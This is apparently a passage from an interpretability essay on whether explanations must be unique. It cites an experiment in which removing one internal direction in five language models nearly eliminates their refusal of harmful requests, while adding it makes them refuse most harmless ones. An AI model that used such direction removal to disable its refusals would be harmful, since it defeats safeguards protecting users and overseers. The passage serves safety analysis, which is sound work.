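Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. If the goal is to predict or control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. Likewise, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Wu and colleagues made a similar argument in the dispute over subspace patching, defending their learned directions partly on the grounds that these let them predict and manipulate the model's behaviour.

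The refusal experiment by He and colleagues is an example of useful partial knowledge. They tested the claim, in five language models, that removing some single direction prevents refusal of more than 90% of harmful requests. They established this with only 120 to 200 interventions per model. Removing the direction reduced the refusal rate for harmful requests from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. Adding such a direction made the models refuse 94.5% to 99.8% of harmless requests.

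Someone assessing how easily these safeguards can fail can use that result without knowing how the model recognises a harmful request, or whether removing another direction would work equally well. But someone trying to protect the safeguards needs evidence about every direction an attacker could use, because guarding one direction helps little if removing another has the same effect.
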